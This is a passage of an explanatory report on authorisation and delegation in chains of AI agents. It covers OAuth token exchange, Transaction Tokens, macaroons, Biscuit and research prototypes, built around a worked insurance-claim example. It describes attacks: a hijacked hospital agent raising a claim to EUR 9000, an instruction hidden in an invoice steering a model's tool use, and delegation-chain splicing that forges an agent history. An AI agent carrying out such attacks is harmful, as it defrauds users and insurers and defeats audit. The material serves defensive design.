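A signature scheme can also fail because of a flaw in its mathematics. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

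If someone breaks the algorithm that the hospital agent signs with, an impostor can forge its signature without stealing a key. If the hospital's issuing authority uses the same algorithm, the impostor can also forge the identity token and pass all four of the insurance agent's checks. Organisations should therefore build agents whose signing algorithm can be replaced without redesigning the whole system. They may need to replace it soon. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which eight technology companies issued, supports the US government's call to move to the new post-quantum standards as soon as possible.

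During the change, the insurer may have to accept both old and new algorithms, and an attacker will choose the weaker one. So the insurer must decide for itself which algorithms it accepts, and stop accepting the old one as soon as its partners have moved. Request signatures that expire within minutes need no replacement, but publishers will have to re-sign long-lived documents such as Agent Cards.

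A hijacked hospital agent's claim for EUR 9000 would pass all four checks, even if the cryptography were perfect. To detect the attack, the insurance agent would have to examine the contents of the claim. Authentication does at least identify the agent that sent the claim, so the insurer can block that agent once someone notices the problem.

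## How does the user's permission reach the last agent?

Once the insurance agent has authenticated the hospital agent, it still has to find out on whose behalf the hospital agent is calling. The patient agent's request to the hospital agent came with an access token that represents the user. The hospital agent can forward this token to the insurance agent, call under an account of its own, or exchange the token for a new one. The insurer's log looks different in each case:

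```
Forwarded token:  user-4821 submitted claim 7731
Own account:      hospital agent submitted claim 7731
Exchanged token:  hospital agent, acting for user-4821, submitted claim 7731
```

Forwarding the user's token takes the least work, but the token identifies only the user. If the hospital agent raises the amount, the log will attribute the change to the user. MCP forbids forwarding tokens this way, and an insurance agent that checks the token's audience would reject it.

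If the hospital agent uses its own account, usually called a service account, the insurer knows which program called, but the user appears only as a name in the claim the hospital agent wrote. The insurance agent then has to rely on the hospital agent's general permission, which may cover every patient the hospital treats. A service account is fine for work that involves no particular user, such as a nightly comparison of payments, but it gives the insurer no evidence that the user wanted the claim.

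An exchange can keep both identities, although that depends on the kind of token that comes back.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, IETF RFC 8693, 2020) distinguishes impersonation tokens from delegation tokens. An impersonation token identifies only the user, so the service that receives it can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both of them.

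An impersonation token can still be safer than a forwarded one, because the authorisation server can limit it to one service, a few minutes or a single use. But both produce the same log entry. A chain of agents needs delegation, since the insurer has to know both whose claim it is paying and which program sent it.

### How a token exchange works

Suppose the patient agent, the hospital and the insurer all accept tokens from one authorisation server, auth.example. (Separate organisations more often each have their own, which makes the exchange harder.) At 09:59 on 1 December 2026, the hospital agent holds the token it received from the patient agent. The token's subject is the user and its audience is the hospital agent.

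1. The hospital agent authenticates to the authorisation server, asks for an exchange and gives the insurance agent as the service it wants to call. It can also ask for particular scopes.
2. It attaches the token it received. This is the subject token, which represents the party on whose behalf the agent is asking.
3. It attaches a second token that identifies the hospital agent itself. This is the actor token, which represents the party that will use the new token.
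4. The server validates both tokens and decides, under its own policy, whether to allow the exchange.
5. The server issues a new token with the user as subject, the hospital agent as actor and the insurance agent as audience.
6. The hospital agent sends the new token to the insurance agent together with the claim.

The actor token is optional. Jones and colleagues give an example of an exchange without one, which results in impersonation. The new token has the same subject and scopes as the old one but doesn't identify the program that requested it. A developer at the hospital who omits the actor token may remove the hospital agent from the insurer's log without noticing, because the calls will still work. Even when the request includes an actor token, the server may leave the actor out of the new token.

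Authenticating the client in step 1 is optional too. Jones and colleagues warn that if a server skips this check, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

### The token at the third hop

The new token will often be a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed text made up of named fields. When the hospital agent calls the insurance agent, the third hop in the chain, the contents could look like this:

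```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "aud": "https://agent.insurer.example/claims",
  "iat": 1796119140,
  "exp": 1796119440,
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "scope": "claims:submit",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://hospital.example/claims-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://patient.example/patient-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" field is the issuer, "aud" is the audience, and "iat" and "exp" are the times of issue and expiry, here 09:59 and 10:04. The first "sub" is the user. The outer "act" is the current actor, the hospital agent, and the "act" nested inside it is the earlier actor, the patient agent. Each exchange adds one "act" field. The token at the first hop had none, because the client program got it when the user logged in, and the token at the second hop had one, for the patient agent. At the fourth hop, the insurance agent would become the outermost actor.

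This token is much better evidence than either alternative, but it doesn't include the claim amount. The scope "claims:submit" covers a claim for EUR 9000 as well as one for EUR 120. OAuth has a separate field, authorization_details, for such details, and Aaron Parecki proposed in December 2025 that the IETF make it more prominent in token exchange.

Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the user withdraws permission at 10:00, the authorisation server can cancel the user's original token, but the insurance agent may keep accepting the new one until 10:04. To avoid that, the insurance agent would have to check the token's status with the server each time, or the server would have to send cancellation notices.

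### Can the insurer rely on the list of earlier actors?

RFC 8693 requires a service that receives a token to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The insurer can therefore set rules for what the hospital agent, as the current actor, may do, but it should not pay a claim because the patient agent is listed as an earlier actor.

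The standard gives no reason, but the token's structure suggests one. The authorisation server signs the whole token once, and the patient agent signs nothing. The signature stops the hospital agent from editing the list but does not show that each handover on it took place.

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, which Chiradeep Chhaya sent to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February 2026, describes a way to obtain a genuine token that contains a false delegation chain. The attack works because the server checks the subject token and the actor token separately. RFC 8693 does not require it to check that the two belong to the same piece of work.

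Applied to the reimbursement claim, the attack could go like this. The hospital also runs a collections agent, which works for the finance department and has never dealt with this user. An attacker who controls the hospital agent finds the collections agent's token in a shared log. The hospital agent then asks for an exchange, with the user's token as the subject token and the collections agent's token as the actor token. Both are genuine and neither has expired, so the server issues a token with these fields:

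```
"sub": "user-4821",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://hospital.example/collections-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://patient.example/patient-agent"
  }
}
```

This token shows the patient agent passing the user's authority to the collections agent, although the two have never been in contact. The hospital agent, which arranged this, does not appear in the token.

#### What the attack assumes

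Chhaya lists five conditions. The system must use nested "act" fields for chains of several agents. The attacker must control an agent that takes part in more than one chain, and must be able to present a subject token and an actor token that don't belong together. The server must fail to compare the two tokens. Somebody must also use the history for more than background information, for example to decide who was responsible for a payment.

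The last condition is the most open to dispute, because under RFC 8693 services are not to base access decisions on earlier actors. Chhaya replies that companies will use in their audits any identity they can log, so it needs protection whatever its status in the standard. That argument is persuasive for audits, but it understates the problem. In the spliced token above, the collections agent is the *current* actor, and RFC 8693 does allow the insurer to base access decisions on the current actor. If the insurer lets the collections agent do things the hospital agent may not, the attacker gains that extra access even though the insurer has followed the standard.

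However, Chhaya counts it as the same attack if the second agent cooperates and hands over its own token. The dishonest agent really has then passed the user's authority to the second agent, so the record is roughly true, although nobody allowed the transfer. Chhaya also argues from the text of the standard and reports no test against a running authorisation server. The write-up's "critical" severity rating therefore seems premature.

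#### How the list replied

The replies came from individual members, not from the working group as a whole. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a draft about agents acting on behalf of users, agreed that there was a "structural blind spot". Jean-François Lombardo of Amazon Web Services was more sceptical. He thought the security guidance should say more, but that each authorisation server has to determine for itself which exchanges are too risky. An agent often chooses its next step while it works, so the server can't predict where a token will end up. Lombardo wanted any standard for chains of actors to go into a separate draft.

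Lombardo also rejected the real-world precedent in Chhaya's report, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. The vulnerability arose because Microsoft's software accepted unsigned tokens and did not check which customer they belonged to, which has little to do with splicing. Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) conceded this point and agreed that the repair did not belong in RFC 8693. Chhaya still asked for the specifications to at least name the attack, since no major authorisation server that Chhaya knew of checked for it.

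#### Do "may_act" and audience checks stop it?

RFC 8693 already has an optional field called "may_act", which lists the parties that may act for the token's subject. If the user's token lists only the hospital agent, the server can refuse an exchange with the collections agent's token. But the check covers only who the actor is, so the splice still works if the collections agent is also on the list because it sometimes handles patients' unpaid bills. Dissanayaka pointed out that nobody can write a complete list at the start, because an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a specialist.

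Dissanayaka suggested comparing the audience of the subject token with the identity in the actor token. The user's token was meant for the hospital agent, so the server would accept it only together with the hospital agent's own actor token. Chhaya agreed that this blocks the basic attack, and then listed ways around it:

- The hospital agent can first ask for a token of the user's that is addressed to the collections agent. If the server issues one without asking whether the hospital agent may pass the authority on, the two tokens will match.
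- A JWT need not have an audience, and it may have several.
- A busy service may run 50 copies of one agent, each with its own identifier, so a simple comparison would reject honest requests.
- If a chain uses several authorisation servers, a later server can't confirm that an earlier one made the comparison.

Chhaya therefore recommends both checks, and says the server should also decide at every exchange whether the agent may pass that user's authority to the next agent. With a single authorisation server, that should stop the attack. It also adds a call to the server at each hop, and if that server failed, every chain that depends on it would stop.

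A simpler precaution is for the server to accept an actor token only from the agent that the token identifies. A server that authenticates the client in step 1 can do this, because it can identify the hospital agent as the requester. With this rule, the attacker would need the collections agent's login credentials or keys, not just a token from a log. RFC 8693 allows this rule but does not require it.

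### Transaction Tokens fix the details of a request

Several IETF drafts would improve on the "act" field, and they differ mainly in who signs what. The most advanced, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), works inside a single trust domain. A central service signs a short-lived JWT once, when a request enters the domain, and every program then passes it on unchanged.

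At the insurer, it could work as follows. The hospital agent's claim arrives at a gateway. The gateway sends the access token and the details of the claim to the insurer's transaction token service, and receives a token containing the user, a narrow scope, a unique transaction number and a set of fixed details:

```
"tctx": {
  "action": "reimburse",
  "max_amount": "120.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
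  "beneficiary": "user-4821"
}
```

The insurance agent must forward this token unchanged. The payment system checks the signature, the trust domain and the expiry time, and can then compare the payment order with the fixed details. If a hijacked insurance agent orders a payment of EUR 9000, the payment system can check the order against the signed limit of EUR 120. The insurance agent could request a replacement token, but the draft forbids replacements that widen the permitted actions. The token service can also refuse amounts from any program except the gateway.

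This is the first mechanism that would catch a wrong amount at the final hop. However, the token service relies on the gateway's report when it signs. If the hospital agent has already raised the amount to EUR 9000, the gateway will report that figure and the service will sign it, unless the insurer has other evidence of what the user approved. The hospital cannot solve this by sending its own Transaction Token, because no program may accept one outside the domain that issued it.

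Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can replay a Transaction Token, so they want it to last for minutes at most. A program can also refuse repeated transaction numbers, just as it refuses repeated nonces. They forbid programs from writing complete tokens to their logs, since anyone who could read the log could reuse them. A program may instead log a hash of the token, or its contents without the signature. The contents are easier to read than a hash, but without the signature they no longer prove anything by themselves.

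#### An extension for agents

A service that receives an ordinary Transaction Token can't tell whether a person made the request directly or three agents handled it first. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds a field that records the first agent in the chain, the most recent agent, and the number of agents so far. The field can also include the lowest security rating of any agent in the chain. An insurer could then allow a payment request that passed through one agent but ask for human approval if it passed through three.

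Each agent should request a replacement token before it calls the next program, so that the token service can update the field. The user, the transaction number and any "act" field stay the same. In RFC 8693 the outermost "act" identifies the current actor, but in Raut's draft it identifies the agent that first obtained the user's access token. A payment system that reads Raut's token by the RFC 8693 rule will attribute the payment to the wrong agent.

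The new field leaves out the agents in the middle. An investigator needs the token service's log to recover the whole sequence, because the service handles every replacement. Raut recommends that the service keep this log but does not require it.

Raut's draft also helps against prompt injection. It requires ordinary software around the language model to handle all token requests. The model must not be able to call or skip the exchange function, and credentials must never appear in its input or output. An instruction hidden in an invoice then can't make the model reveal a token or request a different one. It may still make the model misuse a tool, and the surrounding software will fetch a valid token for it.

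### Other drafts add evidence about each handover

The remaining proposals keep the "act" field and try to make the history behind it trustworthy. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, which are sets of rules that an authorisation server and the services that rely on it can agree to follow. Three are "declared" profiles, in which readers trust the server to report the path correctly, and three are "verified" profiles, which add cryptographic evidence. Within each group, the recipient learns the whole path, part of it or only the current actor, depending on the profile. This choice affects privacy. For example, an insurer might need to know that a hospital agent handled a claim, but not that a psychiatric clinic's agent did so before it.

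In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) see two gaps in "act". It identifies each agent but omits the limits that applied at each hop, and the authorisation server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. Liu and colleagues would fill both gaps with an ordered list of delegation records next to "act". If one record limited the hospital agent to EUR 120, the insurance agent could compare that limit with the claim.

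Different kinds of token currently represent actors in different ways, so *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) defines one structure for all of them. The draft also covers how to tie current and earlier actors to their cryptographic keys. Two companion drafts add signatures, and it matters a great deal who signs.

In *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), the authorisation server that adds an actor to the token also signs a receipt for that hop. The insurance agent can check the receipts from earlier servers, so it doesn't have to trust the last server for the entire history. This protects the agent if the last server is malicious or faulty. Receipts don't prevent splicing, because an honest server that accepts a mismatched pair of tokens will also sign a valid receipt for that hop.

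In McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs*, each agent signs a statement that it took part and which target it authorised. The statements form a hash chain, meaning that each one includes a hash of the one before. In simplified form, the proof for hop *i* is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = Sign*<sub>i</sub>*(*agent<sub>i</sub>*, *target<sub>i</sub>*, *H*(*p*<sub>*i*−1</sub>))

where Sign*<sub>i</sub>* is that agent's signature and *H* is a hash function. Removing or replacing an earlier proof changes its hash and breaks every proof after it. A collections agent's token from a shared log is no longer enough for a splice, since the attacker would also need the collections agent to sign its place in this user's chain. The insurance agent does need a trustworthy source for every agent's public key, and McGuinness assumes that the parties have arranged this beforehand.

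Signing each hop would make the history much harder to forge, but a hospital agent that signs its hop correctly can still raise the amount.

### None of the drafts is a finished standard

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. A draft lasts at most six months unless its authors renew it, and it has no official standing until a working group adopts it. The IETF (2026) minutes of an OAuth group discussion on 1 June record that George Fletcher, who co-wrote *Transaction Tokens*, asked how the group should choose among all the drafts about AI, because there were too many for one person to read.

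As of early December 2026, only RFC 8693 is a published standards-track document. The table gives the latest known version of each proposal.

| Proposal | Who signs what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction Tokens | One service per trust domain signs the user, scope and fixed details of a request | Working-group draft, version 11 of 30 July 2026. The group has reached consensus but had not yet sent it for final approval in late November |
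| Transaction Tokens For Agents | The same service also signs the first and latest agent and the number of agents | Individual draft of October 2026, valid until 4 May 2027 |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | The authorisation server signs the path, and the verified profiles add cryptographic evidence | Individual draft of 15 June 2026, valid until 17 December |
| Delegation chain (Liu and colleagues) | Adds a record for each delegation, to include its limits and the delegating agent's confirmation | Individual draft of 6 June 2026, valid until 8 December |
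| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Defines a common "act" structure for tokens that the authorisation server signs | Individual draft. The version of 30 April 2026 expired on 1 November |
| Actor receipts | Each authorisation server signs the hop it added | Individual draft, with an editor's copy from April 2026 |
| Actor-signed hop proofs (McGuinness) | Each agent signs its own participation and target | Individual draft of 4 July 2026, valid until 5 January 2027 |

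An organisation building a chain now can use RFC 8693 with actor tokens, strict audience checks and authenticated clients, while treating earlier actors as unconfirmed. Transaction Tokens are probably stable enough to try inside one trust domain. Making a payment system depend on any of the individual drafts would be risky, because their fields may change or their authors may abandon them.

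## What stops an agent in the middle from enlarging the permission?

Tokens and signed histories can show the insurer which agents handled the user's claim. They don't stop the hospital agent from asking for more than the user allowed. That takes a rule about the permission itself. Let *S<sub>i</sub>* be the scope at hop *i*, the set of actions that the permission sent over that hop allows. A chain obeys attenuation if, for every hop,

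*S*<sub>*i*+1</sub> ⊆ *S<sub>i</sub>*

In practice a scope is a handful of fields, which a program can compare one at a time. The maximum amount must not rise, no permitted action may be added, the beneficiary must stay the same and the expiry time must not become later.

A valid signature doesn't show that an agent kept within the permission it received. Checking the signature doesn't involve the scope from the previous hop, so the hospital agent's signature is just as valid on a claim for EUR 9000 as on one for EUR 120. Either the last agent has to compare the scopes itself, or the credential must let agents in the middle narrow its scope but not widen it.

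### Macaroons: anyone can add a restriction, nobody can remove one

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a credential of this kind. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (called caveats) in readable text, and one authentication code at the end. The same service creates the macaroon and eventually acts on it.

In the reimbursement example, that service is the insurer's payment system. Suppose it creates a macaroon when the user logs in at the insurer. It chooses an identifier and a secret root key *K*, which it never shares. The codes are then HMACs, computed in a chain:

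*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC*<sub>K</sub>*(identifier)
*s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC<sub>*s*<sub>0</sub></sub>("caller = insurance agent")
*s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC<sub>*s*<sub>1</sub></sub>("amount ≤ EUR 120")
*s*<sub>3</sub> = HMAC<sub>*s*<sub>2</sub></sub>("claim = 7731")

Each code serves as the key for the next one, and a macaroon contains only the latest code.

1. The payment system computes *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> and gives the user's client program the identifier, the first restriction and *s*<sub>1</sub>.
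2. The client adds the limit of EUR 120, computes *s*<sub>2</sub> and sends the longer macaroon to the patient agent without *s*<sub>1</sub>. The patient agent passes it on.
3. The hospital agent adds the claim number, computes *s*<sub>3</sub> and sends the result to the insurance agent.
4. The insurance agent attaches the macaroon to its payment order.
5. The payment system looks up *K*, recomputes the whole chain from the readable text and compares the last code with *s*<sub>3</sub>. It then tests every restriction against the order, and pays only if all of them hold.

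Suppose the hospital agent wants EUR 9000. It can change "120" to "9000" in the text or delete the line, but then it needs a new code, which must be computed with the key *s*<sub>1</sub>. The hospital agent only received *s*<sub>2</sub>, and nobody can work backwards from an HMAC to its key. It can add its own line, "amount ≤ EUR 9000", with a valid code, but the order must satisfy both limits, so the lower one still applies.

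The client has to keep its earlier macaroon secret, because anyone who finds it has a version without the limit. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so the payment system added a restriction on the caller, which it can enforce only if it authenticates its callers. The limit applies to each payment separately, so the payment system still has to check claim numbers for duplicates.

A restriction can also require proof from another service. For example, the client might require a fresh confirmation from an approval service that shows the amount to the user. The approval service's proof is also a macaroon, which may expire after a few seconds. The payment system needs no prior relationship with the approval service, because the restriction includes the key for checking the proof, encrypted under the chain's previous code. The payment system can recompute that code and decrypt the key.

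All of this takes little computing time. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature, a common kind at the time, took 458.

### Biscuit: every agent can check the chain

The main drawback of macaroons is that only the payment system can verify them. The insurance agent can read "amount ≤ EUR 120", but it can't tell whether the hospital agent made up the entire macaroon. The payment system can't safely share *K* with the insurance agent, because anyone with *K* can create a macaroon with any restrictions or none.

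Biscuit replaces the HMACs with digital signatures. According to Docs.rs' *Crate biscuit_auth*, the documentation for its Rust library, a Biscuit token is a chain of signed blocks. The issuer uses a private root key to sign the first block and a new public key, and the token's holder gets the matching private key. To add a restriction, the holder uses that key to sign another block, which includes another new public key, and passes on only the newest private key. The hospital agent can't rewrite the client's block because it never had the key that signed it.

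Anyone who has the root public key, including the hospital agent and the insurance agent, can verify the result. The root key could belong to the user, in which case the token would come directly from the user rather than from a login service at the insurer. The insurer would then need a reliable way to obtain the user's public key.

Biscuit has its own rule language for restrictions. The client's could look like this:

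```
check if operation("reimburse"), beneficiary("user-4821"),
  amount($a), $a <= 120;
```

When a claim arrives, the insurer's software supplies the actual operation, beneficiary and amount as facts, and the check fails for EUR 9000. A dishonest hospital agent couldn't get around this by adding a block that states the amount as 120, because the checks in a block ignore facts from later blocks.

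In an example from Biscuit's documentation, a token granting access to several files is 249 bytes long, and it grows to 385 bytes when its holder restricts it to reading one file. Biscuit is now an Eclipse Foundation project, and the foundation lists a 6.0.0 release from June 2025 and versions for Rust, Java, Python, JavaScript and Haskell.

### A test on an A2A chain

Donno and colleagues built neither of these into their reimbursement workflow. They ran the workflow in four configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one, to test how well a simpler set of checks would work.

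| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Size of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Plain A2A | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed description of the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the user's authorisation, which travels along the whole chain | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A newly signed envelope around each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The evidence in C2 contains a hash of the authorisation, the list of agents on the path with their scopes, the times of issue and expiry, and a nonce. An HMAC protects the evidence, and every component that creates or checks it has the same secret key.

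The researchers tried 15 attacks, and the checks rejected 14. Five of these changed one field of the authorisation: the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action. The hash then no longer matched. In the other nine, the attacker

- impersonated the sender, or altered the request text, the caller's description or the evidence on the way
- inserted an unauthorised agent into the path or redirected the claim to another destination
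- replayed a request, replayed an authorisation or used one that had expired.

The attack that succeeded added the action "approve_reimbursement" to the scope that the patient agent gave the hospital agent, which was only supposed to validate the claim. The path check confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order and that the path ended at the insurance agent, but it never compared one scope with the next. Donno and colleagues ran this attack against the path check alone. An outsider without the secret key could not have put the wider scope into a complete request, so the result shows that a check is missing, not that the whole system can be broken.

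They also repeated five of the rejected attacks 100 times each. The prototype rejected all 500 attempts and accepted all 400 honest runs. These figures are weak evidence about detection rates, because each repetition gave the same program the same kind of input, and a different attack might get through every time.

#### When the hospital agent has the key

In a separate experiment, the hospital agent had its own signing key and the shared secret key, as a real participant in this design would. It raised the maximum from EUR 120 to EUR 9000 and recomputed the hash of the authorisation. It then added its normal entry to the path, which also produced a new valid HMAC over the evidence, and signed a new request with its own key. The claim passed every check, including those in the insurance agent's application.

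Adding the missing scope comparison would not have prevented this, because an agent with the shared key can rewrite the original scope along with its own. If it sets both to EUR 9000, the comparison passes. Attenuation therefore needs both a comparison at each hop and a starting scope that no agent in the middle can rewrite.

Macaroons also use HMACs, but the same hospital agent could not enlarge the permission in one. The agents in the prototype all share the key that protects the whole authorisation, whereas an agent that receives a macaroon gets only the latest code in the chain, which lets it extend the list but not rewrite it. Donno and colleagues name macaroons as one possible remedy. Others are to preserve the originator's signature along the whole chain or to have every agent sign its own delegation.

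#### Cost and limits

The median delay of 5.11 milliseconds is small when a language model may take several seconds to answer. The slowest 5% of runs took more than 13.2 milliseconds. The data grew to about seven and a half times its original size, which matters little for one claim but could add up in a long chain.

The prototype used a fixed path on a single computer, so its timings exclude network delays, and the agents had each other's keys from the start. It also kept its lists of used nonces in memory and lost them at every restart. Nobody tested what happens when two copies of a claim arrive at the same moment, which could realistically lead to a double payment.

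### Four other designs

Several research groups have proposed broader systems for controlling what agents may do to or for one another. Not all of these systems address attenuation, even where their descriptions sound similar.

**SAGA** (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) limits who may contact an agent and how often. Users register their agents with a central service called the Provider and write a contact policy for each. The insurer's policy might let the hospital agent start 15 conversations. For each one, the hospital agent fetches a one-time key from the Provider, and the two agents use it to derive a shared secret. The insurance agent then issues a token, encrypted with that secret, that expires after a set time or number of requests. These limits cap the damage a hijacked hospital agent can do, but SAGA doesn't check individual requests against the user's permission. The token contains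 no amount, so a hijacked agent with a token for ten requests can send ten inflated claims.

**HDP** (Human Delegation Provenance; Dalugoda, 2026) aims to preserve the user's original authorisation in a token. The token's first signature covers the user's identity, a written statement of intent and optional lists of permitted tools and resources. Each agent adds a record of what it did, and the signature on each record covers everything before it. If the hospital agent changes the authorisation or deletes a record, verification fails. But HDP only records the scope, so the insurer's own software has to check whether a claim for EUR 9000 falls within it.

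Version 0.1 also has a weakness much like the one in the experiment above. All its signatures use the issuer's key, so an agent adding a record must either have that key or ask the issuer to sign. If the agents have the key, the hospital agent can sign a new authorisation for any amount. If they ask the issuer, they can no longer extend the chain offline. Dalugoda plans a separate key for each agent in version 0.2.

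*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the limits on an agent's capabilities into signed credentials when they are issued. The limits are set in stages, from the agent's developer through its operator to the running session, and no stage can grant more than the one before. An administrator's mistake in a later policy therefore can't widen these limits. This is attenuation in the full sense, but so far it is only a proposal. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave proofs and benchmarks for later.

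**NostrAgent** (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) publishes each delegation as a signed message on Nostr, a network of relay servers that store and forward messages. The verifier follows the chain from the last delegation back to the first and runs seven checks at every hop. Three test whether the capabilities, resources and actions are subsets of those one hop earlier, a comparison missing from the A2A prototype. The other four cover the length of the chain, the expiry time, whether each delegation comes from the agent that received the previous one, and whether the chain contains a loop.

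One convention weakens these checks. An empty list of resources or actions means "unrestricted", which is convenient for a user who doesn't want to list everything at the start. But an agent in the middle can use an empty list as well:

```
Hop 1 resources: claim-7731
Hop 2 resources: (empty)
Hop 3 resources: claim-8002
```

The empty list counts as a subset of the one at hop 1, and any list is allowed after an empty one, so both comparisons succeed and the original restriction disappears. Larsen and Moghaddam disclose this gap. Capabilities don't have it, because their lists are not allowed to be empty. A verifier could close the gap for resources and actions by carrying forward everything that earlier hops excluded, instead of comparing each hop only with its neighbour.

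The table shows how each design would deal with the inflated claim, and what evidence there is for its performance.

| Design | Would it stop a hospital agent from raising the limit to EUR 9000? | What its authors measured |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | No | It blocked seven of eight kinds of attack, and in the eighth the attacker had a valid token. It added 0.165 seconds to tasks of 28 to 365 seconds |
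| HDP | Only if the insurer's software compares the claim with the recorded scope | No experiment. The paper estimates less than 2 ms and 4 to 8 KB for ten hops |
| InterSAGE | Yes in principle, if the signed limits include the amount | Nothing yet |
| NostrAgent | Probably not: its labels can restrict actions but can't express a relation such as "at most" | Checking four hops took 0.062 ms, and 17 of 19 failure modes passed tests |

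None of the four offers a tested way to handle the EUR 9000 claim. Macaroons and Biscuit are older and narrower, but they can enforce restrictions such as a limit on the amount.

### Withdrawing permission partway through a task

Suppose the user cancels the claim at 10:00, when the hospital agent already has its authorisation. Offline verification, an advertised feature of several of these designs, is a disadvantage here because a program that contacts nobody can't detect the cancellation.

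The simplest remedy is to give each token a short lifetime. In HDP, each token expires and is valid only in the session for which it was issued, instead of being checked against a central list of cancelled tokens. The default lifetime is 24 hours, though Dalugoda recommends minutes for sensitive uses. Too short a lifetime can make a legitimate task fail, for example when the hospital agent waits half an hour for a doctor to confirm the treatment.

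SAGA adds a limit on the number of requests, and this brings a measurable trade-off. If an agent makes *m* requests and each token covers *Q* of them, the total overhead is about

(*r* + *t*) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉

where *r* is the time for a round trip to the Provider and *t* is the time for the cryptography, which Syros and colleagues measured at 7 milliseconds. The brackets mean rounding up. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds and tokens for ten requests, 100 requests cost 1.57 seconds in total. Tokens for a single request would raise that to 15.7 seconds, but a hijacked agent could then send only one more request after the user blocks it.

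When the user blocks an agent, the Provider stops giving it new keys, but the agent can still use an existing token until it expires or runs out of requests. This is because the receiving agent routinely checks the token's holder, expiry and remaining requests, but not the current contact policy. To cut off access at once, the receiving agent would also have to delete the token. The arrangement relies heavily on the Provider, which keeps the registry and enforces the policies, according to *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026). SAGA's security analysis assumes that the Provider follows the rules.

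A payment system that keeps its macaroon root keys in a database can cancel a whole chain by deleting the entry for one identifier. Every macaroon that any agent derived from the original then fails, however many restrictions the agents have added. This works because the payment system checks the macaroons itself. According to Biscuit's documentation, the token does not provide revocation, so services that accept Biscuits have to keep and share their own list of cancelled tokens.

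In NostrAgent, the user revokes a chain by publishing a new version of the first delegation marked as revoked. Any verifier that later follows the chain will reach the revoked delegation and reject everything below it. On a local test network, the change became visible on all three relays after a median of 337 milliseconds. But a verifier that uses a saved copy won't see the change, and dishonest relays could show different versions to different agents. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their design can't detect this.

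In all these systems, the time of the last check matters most. If the insurance agent checks for cancellation when the claim arrives and orders the payment ten minutes later, a cancellation in between has no effect. The payment system should check again immediately before it pays. Once the payment has gone through, a user who cancels needs a refund, which is a new transaction and may need a new authorisation.

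### A scope can't express what the user wanted

Even perfect attenuation only keeps a request within the limits that somebody wrote down. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give a formal version of the problem. For an action *α*, let *R*(*α*) be the result of the service's access check and *I* the set of actions that the owner of the agent really intends. An attack succeeds if

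*R*(*α*) = valid and *α* ∉ *I*

One example is an agent with permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount. The access check authorises any refund below the limit, but it can't determine whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent.

Kaul and colleagues propose an extra check before every action, based on rules the owner has written and signed. The strictest verdict applies, and a human reviewer can't approve anything the original authorisation excludes. Such rules catch more unwanted actions than a list of permissions does, but the owner has to think of each one in advance.

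Suppose the user tells the client program, "Claim back my physiotherapy session from last week, unless my employer's plan has already paid." HDP could carry this sentence in its intent field, and the signature would show that nobody had altered it. But no server can decide by comparing fields whether a payment fits the sentence. The insurer could use a language model to judge, but the model would have to rely on the hospital agent's description of the treatment.

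The client can translate part of the sentence into fields that a server can check, such as a treatment code, a date and a claim number. Each field limits what a hijacked agent can do. But the hospital agent could still claim EUR 120 for a session that the patient booked and then missed. The amount, date, treatment code and beneficiary would all be within the limits, and the insurer would pay.

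## What is lost at the border between two clouds or frameworks?

A limit of EUR 120 protects the user only if it reaches the payment system in a form that system can process. That is fairly easy when all parties accept tokens from one authorisation server. But in the example chain, the hospital agent runs in Microsoft's cloud and the insurance agent in Amazon's, and the hospital and the insurer would normally each have their own authorisation server.

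The claim crosses two borders before payment. At the third hop, it leaves the hospital's cloud in an A2A message. At the fourth, the insurance agent turns that message into an MCP tool call. The table shows what each receiver typically gets if developers add nothing to the two protocols.

| | Hospital agent to insurance agent (A2A) | Insurance agent to payment system (MCP) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Text, files or structured data | A tool name, with arguments that the insurance agent chose |
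| Credential | A new one for the hospital agent | A new one for the insurance agent |
| User's identity | Often just a name in the claim | Often missing, or one of the arguments |
| Limit of EUR 120 | Text in the claim, or free-form metadata | Missing, unless the tool has a field for it |
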